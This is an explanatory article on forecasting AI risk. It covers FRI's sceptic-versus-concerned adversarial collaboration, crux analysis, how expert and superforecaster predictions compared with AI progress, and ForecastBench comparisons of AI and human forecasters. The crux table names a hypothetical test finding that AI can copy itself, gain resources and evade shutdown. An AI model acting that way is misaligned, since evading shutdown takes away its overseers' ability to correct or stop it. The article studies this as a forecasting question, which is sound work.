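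People may not be able to put a meaningful number on such a small chance. FRI surveyed several hundred members of the public, whose median estimate for AI extinction by 2100 was 2%, between those of the two groups in the tournament. When FRI showed the same people the known odds of some rare events, such as dying from a lightning strike, and asked again, their median fell to one in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. In a follow-up that left out the rarest examples, several people just chose the lowest number on offer, so they may have meant only "very unlikely". The effect would probably be smaller for superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities, and for experts, many of whom had settled views beforehand, but FRI had not yet tested this when Karger gave the interview in 2024. Until somebody does, the difference between 0.38% and 3% is better evidence that the groups disagree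 than of how large the risk is.

### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

Other critics thought the debate had been too limited. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants were meeting the arguments about AI extinction for the first time, among a dozen other questions. Damien Laird, who also took part, noticed that team discussion dwindled over the months. FRI therefore ran an adversarial collaboration on AI alone in April and May 2023, in which people who disagreed worked together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger, Tetlock and colleagues, reported the results in March 2024, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a version in December 2025.

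The study had 11 "sceptical" participants, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, who had all given AI extinction less than a 1% chance in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, had recommended some of them as good advocates, which addresses the complaint that the tournament had lacked such advocates. FRI chose the groups because they disagreed, so the gap between them doesn't show how far apart experts and superforecasters are in general.

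Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The two groups argued on an online forum and in about 35 moderated video calls, where participants had to summarise the other side's position. The sceptics also had a reading list on AI risk and question sessions with specialists, one of them from DeepMind. The study therefore tested more thoroughly whether the case for concern would persuade sceptics than whether the sceptics' case would persuade concerned participants.

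The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six credited the response of governments and the public after the release of GPT-4 that spring, rather than anything the sceptics had said.

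The groups also disagreed when the question included catastrophes with many survivors. When FRI asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 32% and 1%.

At the end, each side could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms the other side used, and most people said they were satisfied with the opposing group. Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence that misunderstanding was not the cause of the disagreement, though they say deeper understanding might take longer than eight weeks.

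### Looking for cruxes

The participants also looked for cruxes, nearer-term questions whose answers would change their views of the long-run risk. They and FRI came up with about 250 ideas, and the participants made forecasts on the most promising, nearly all of which would resolve by 2030. For each question, participants estimated the chance of the event and the chance of an existential catastrophe if it happened. FRI used those answers to calculate the chance of a catastrophe if the event did not happen.

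Suppose a person puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% and gives a certain event a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, she will raise her estimate to 30%, and if it does not, she will lower it to 5%. Her answers are consistent, because 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. On average, she expects her estimate to change by 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 percentage points.

FRI's own measure, the "value of information", uses logarithms, so that a move from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for more than one from 15% to 16%. It starts from a standard measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no event with probability p:

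H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

H is highest at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. The value of a crux is the amount by which a person expects H to fall once she learns the answer. In the example, using natural logarithms, H is 0.325 before she learns the answer and averages 0.2 × 0.611 + 0.8 × 0.199 = 0.281 afterwards, so the crux would remove about 14% of her uncertainty on average.

Few real cruxes did as well. Even when FRI picked out each person's own best question, the median was 5.3% for the concerned group and 9.5% for the sceptics. The table gives the group medians for some of the stronger candidates:

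| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens: concerned | Chance it happens: sceptics | Risk if it happens: concerned | Risk if it happens: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Three of five named AI alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.10% |
| Superforecasters' median for AI extinction reaches 5% | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
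| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.20% |
| Most people who have studied the problem accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.10% |

The event in the top row came closest to bringing the groups together. The question is whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body will reach that finding by the end of 2030. For the median pair of a sceptic and a concerned participant, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. If the event happened, the median sceptic's estimate of the risk would rise tenfold, but only from 0.1% to 1%, which would close less than one percentage point of the gap.

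The sceptics' forecasts are so low that no crux could be expected to move them far. Someone at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of reaching 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Large expected changes would have to come mostly from the concerned group.

For both groups, the most informative question that would resolve by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned participants would react strongly if alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, changed their minds, but the median sceptic would not react at all. Some popular topics of public debate were useless as cruxes. The median participant in each group would learn nothing about the risk if the United States averaged 4% economic growth until 2030, or if its government required companies to test AI systems before releasing them.

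These figures are rough because most come from ten-minute forecasts, and small changes could matter a lot. In a ten-minute forecast, the median concerned participant put the risk at 37% if AI caused two deadly incidents of increasing size by 2030. When people had about an hour to consider a version of this question, the figure was 17%, lower than if no such incidents happened. FRI also asked about each crux separately, so several surprises together might move people much further. Karger says he has seen no good data on whether people can predict how they will react to new information. The study therefore shows that participants did not expect this decade's events to bring their views closer together, but it doesn't show whether those events will do so.

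### Agreement beyond 2100

The groups were much closer on what AI will eventually be able to do. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at the mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They also gave similar chances that AI would do severe harm within the next thousand years, 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. Severe harm included extinction, a halving of the population, and a fall in human well-being below 4 on a scale of 10.

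A risk can be low this century but high over a longer period. For example, a constant yearly risk that adds up to 30% over a thousand years comes to only about 2.7% by 2100. But the question covered a wider range of harms as well as a longer period, so the answers do not show that the groups agree about extinction over a thousand years. Many of the sceptics still considered their own estimates worrying. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

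The two groups differed most on timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics gave a 20% chance that people would build powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, because of coordinated decisions or prohibitive costs, compared with 4% for the concerned group. Yet the concerned participants were more optimistic about life with powerful AI if humanity survived its arrival, and expected well-being to be high. The sceptics thought a drawn-out, disappointing outcome more likely.

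Rosenberg and colleagues attribute the remaining dispute to disagreements about how soon AI will far surpass humans, how often it will develop goals that lead to extinction, how hard it will be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. They also see a deeper difference in outlook that goes beyond AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many steps and no real-world demonstration. The concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived, and gave more weight to theory. The evidence for this last explanation comes mainly from what participants wrote, and Karger concedes that it is much harder to test with data than the other explanations.

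## How have forecasts about AI turned out, and can AI now forecast as well as people?

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known outcomes. FRI scored the forecasts that September and summarised the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. Three of the AI questions concerned the best scores language models would reach on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long passages). The fourth was when an AI system would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group had put on what actually happened:

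| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters expected slower technical progress than the experts did in both AI and climate technology, which made them less accurate on AI but more accurate on climate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024; the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Plants that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

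Across all 38 questions, the most accurate group in the tournament beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that chance could explain. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individuals did not beat two mechanical rules, one that always predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The average expert in *Expert Political Judgment* had similarly lost to a rule that predicted more of the same. Many of the tournament's questions suited such rules because they were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

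FRI had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run estimates to trust. But participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of the various risks by 2100, so nobody can dismiss either the worried or the unworried participants as poor forecasters.

The result does not show that forecasting skill is irrelevant to judging extinction risk. There were only 38 questions, and many could be answered correctly by predicting no change, so luck makes up a good part of anyone's score and would hide a modest correlation. Only a few of the questions were about AI, so a participant who foresaw the Olympiad medal could lose that advantage by misjudging the price of hydrogen. Most of the dispute about extinction concerns what happens once very powerful AI exists, which none of the questions covered. More XPT questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher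 Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

### A larger panel

FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began its surveys in the summer of 2025 and launched publicly that November. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which Tetlock co-wrote, reported on the first three waves. The panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions. More than half of the computer scientists were professors, and 20 of the industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, which partly answers the complaint that the XPT had the wrong experts.

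Superforecasters and experts mostly agreed this time, though where they differed, the experts tended to expect faster progress. Individual experts differed from each other much more than the two groups did. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040, but a quarter of the experts said 81% or more and another quarter said 30% or less.

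FRI misreported one of the early results. It wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. FRI had asked what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, pick each of three scenarios as the closest match to reality. Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, starting with a post titled *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s …*, pointed out that the closest match may still be a poor one, and that a share of votes is not a probability. Someone certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" should answer 23%, even if she sees no chance of "rapid" getting the most votes. FRI corrected the wording, and the figure is now presented as a forecast of the panel's future opinion, which cannot be converted into a probability of rapid progress.

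The panel's expectations rose over the following year. In the eighth wave, from April and May 2026, FRI repeated a question about AI's impact by 2040, measured on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7 on the scale, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the average expected level among people who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

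The same wave included a question about artificial general intelligence. This meant a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost. The median member of each group gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. In the XPT, the superforecasters had predicted advanced AI 14 years later than the experts did, although that question used a different definition.

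### LEAP's forecasts against events

Many of these forecasts were out of date within months. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours who joined the panel in August 2025, compared some of them with events in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The table combines his figures with FRI's own:

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who was higher than most) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
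| Best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 | 14% (median expert) | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| METR time horizon by end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 hours (superforecasters) | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
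| AI solves, or helps to solve, a Millennium Prize problem | 60% by 2040 (median expert) | September 2026 |

METR's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that an AI system completes 80% of the time. It was an hour and a half when the survey's eighth wave opened. Before the wave closed three weeks later, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had almost reached the level the panel expected for December.

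The programming result is less dramatic than it looks because the score came from 15 problems, of which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five, as a reader of FRI's post on the fourth wave, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, noted. Earlier models had solved three between them. Even so, GPT-5.2's 33% matched the median expert's forecast for the end of 2030.

Mathematics was the biggest surprise. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median answer was that AI would not solve an open problem of this kind until about 2054. Todd had given a 7% chance of a Millennium Prize solution by December 2027. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) reports that as late as the summer of 2026, the best human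 and AI forecasters put the chance of one that year at 5%.

Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most panellists expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees there has been none. AI assisted 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, not far above the 4% most people had expected. Todd thinks only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to 18. *AI 2027*, a scenario known for its fast pace, underestimated revenue: it had the largest company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Overall, though, events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed.

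This record probably makes the forecasters look somewhat worse than they were. A forecast for the end of 2026 can prove too low in July but can't be shown to be too high until the year is over, so the first misses to appear are nearly all underestimates. Todd's guess of $225 billion for revenue at the end of 2026 may still turn out too high. The misses are also related. Todd blames his own partly on not knowing, in early 2025, whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and anyone who guessed wrong about that would have been too low on mathematics, programming and revenue together. Even so, the record is a serious failure for a panel whose purpose, as Tetlock described it in an essay for Bloomberg, is to replace overconfident pronouncements about AI with precise predictions.

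Later waves covered harms and benefits. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the ninth wave, from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. The median expert also attributed to AI about 30% of the total risk of such a catastrophe from any cause under slow progress, and about two-thirds under rapid progress. Both groups gave an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would block the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but this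 did not count because the models had already been released.

The tenth wave, from June and July 2026, produced the forecasts in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% over the past two decades. The median expert also expects American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 in that case, instead of 85. The panel expects life satisfaction to stay much the same either way.

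### ForecastBench

If experts and superforecasters both struggle to predict how AI will develop, one option is to ask AI systems. FRI has tested these systems' general forecasting ability since 2024 on ForecastBench, a benchmark Tetlock helped to design. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that all the questions are about future events, so the answers cannot be in a model's training data.

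Each round has 500 questions. Half are "dataset" questions, which software generates from regularly updated sources such as Yahoo Finance, Wikipedia and records of armed conflict. The rest are "market" questions from Polymarket, Metaculus and two other forecasting platforms. FRI considers market questions the better test of human-like skill, because many concern one-off events that call for judgment. For these questions, forecasters see the platform's probability from ten days before their answers are due.

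Since March 2026, FRI has reported scores on an index:

Index = 100 × (1 − √B)

B is the Brier score after an adjustment for difficulty. A forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 100. One who answers 50% to everything has a B of 0.25, whose square root is 0.5, and so scores 50. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, explains that a score in between, such as 68.9, is what a forecaster would get by giving 68.9% to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that didn't.

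FRI adjusts the scores because people and AI systems answered different questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's code and data, explains how the adjustment works for market questions. FRI takes the forecaster's squared error and subtracts the squared error of the market's probability on the day the forecasts were due. If the market said 60%, the forecaster said 70% and the event happened, the market's squared error is 0.16, the forecaster's is 0.09, and the adjusted score is −0.07. To get B, FRI averages these adjusted scores and adds back the market's average squared error over the whole pool of questions. Dataset questions have no market price, so FRI has to estimate their difficulty from how other forecasters scored.

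Scores from different months are therefore not comparable. In April 2026, Good Judgment Inc. celebrated the superforecasters' lead on market questions, 80.3 to 75.8, in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. By August the superforecasters' score had fallen to 75.6 because the pool of questions had become harder, although their forecasts from July 2024 had not changed.

On 16 July 2026, FRI announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several language models and uses another model to weigh their reasoning. It was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. AI systems had already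 matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. By mid-October, according to Harford, the overall index was 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models without special tuning.

Being statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters does not show that the AI systems are equally accurate, because only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August, and a sample that small could easily miss a moderate difference. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap like the one FRI observed would arise by chance about 41% of the time, so the gap is no reason to think they differ. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14% to 16%. FRI said the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead, and warned that the comparison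 with 2024 forecasts "grows less reliable over time".

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment Inc., which sells superforecasters' forecasts, replied a week later in *Not So Fast*. Its main complaint was that FRI compares AI systems that keep improving with a single set of human forecasts from July 2024. The 39 superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, whereas teams and frequent updating had been central to the Good Judgment Project's success. The baseline gets some benefit from combining forecasts because it is the median of all 39, but superforecasters can do much better when they work in teams and update often. FRI's result is therefore little guide to how AI would fare against a team of them.

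The company also disliked the questions. FRI's examples of market questions included whether Lionel Messi would outscore Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest on record. Both depend on statistics a machine can easily look up. Superforecasters on the LEAP panel had raised similar doubts months earlier. In the fifth wave, their median forecast was that AI would beat the ForecastBench baseline by 2028, sooner than the experts (2030) or the public (2033) expected. But the company reported in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that many thought the milestone would mean little. One forecaster observed that if enough systems were entered, one of them would eventually pass by chance.

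A third objection was that AI systems may simply copy the market. FRI had found a correlation of 0.994 between the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and the market prices it had seen. Dominus calculated that a forecaster who submitted the displayed price unchanged would score about 70.9 on market questions. Of 527 entries, 442 did clearly worse than that. Cassi's system, at 76.6, and the superforecasters, at 75.6, came closest to showing that they could improve on the market, but their leads are not secure once one allows for the number of entries tested. FRI's baseline models scored 68.1 when they saw the price and 51.5, barely better than guessing, when they did not.

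The criticism that AI entries copy market prices is therefore fair for most of them but weak for the top system. The superforecasters also had the prices, and one of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

Good Judgment Inc. preferred a test by the Financial Times, which compared an AI system with markets and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. The AI matched the market and relied heavily on it. Superforecasters beat the market in September 2025, when they were certain of a cut and the market put the probability in the low 90s. But on a single question, a correct forecast of 100% beats one of, for example, 92% by only 0.0064 in Brier score, and a forecaster who is certain and wrong loses far more than that.

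FRI planned to collect new superforecasts in the autumn of 2026, and Harford wrote in October that the work was under way. No results appear to have come out by early December. Good Judgment Inc. expects the new forecasts to go out of date too unless superforecasters can work together and update them. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, its chief executive, Warren Hatch, calls for an open competition that allows both.

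### People and AI on the same questions

The forecasting platform Metaculus already runs contests in which people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. These contests avoid relying on the old baseline. They also avoid backtests, which ask a model about events that have already happened, so it may have had access to the answers. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, treats several claims of parity with people as inconclusive and recommends live tournaments.

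In the summer 2026 contest, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, as Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. That gap is far too small to distinguish from luck. The professionals had led by 9 to 20 points in the four contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025, and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Good Judgment Inc.'s statement in July that the professionals had won every contest "by a large margin" was therefore already out of date. The best individuals still have an edge, since four of the ten professionals beat every AI system. The close result also depends on picking good systems, since a team of all 274 AI entrants lost by 12 points.

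The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). He now works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, so he has an interest in the matter. He argues that forecasters often rely on judgment because the research would take too long, and that an AI system can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

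These contests mostly use short-run questions with clear outcomes. Policymakers more often want conditional forecasts, such as how a new law would change the risk of some harm. FRI's conditional trees and cruxes also depend on such forecasts. When FRI tested AI systems about a year ago, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Researchers who spoke to Alexander thought AI systems were still behind the best superforecasters, and FRI is preparing a new test. It is also using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, to study forecasts of cause and effect. Unlike with a real election, researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

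In September 2026, FRI launched a dashboard on which several leading language models continually estimate the chance of various disasters. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes the dashboard. The case for using models this way is that the best ones approach superforecasters' accuracy. They have shown that accuracy on questions that resolve within months, but they made the same mistake as human forecasters about the pace of AI, when both gave the Millennium Prize solution a 5% chance in the summer before it arrived.
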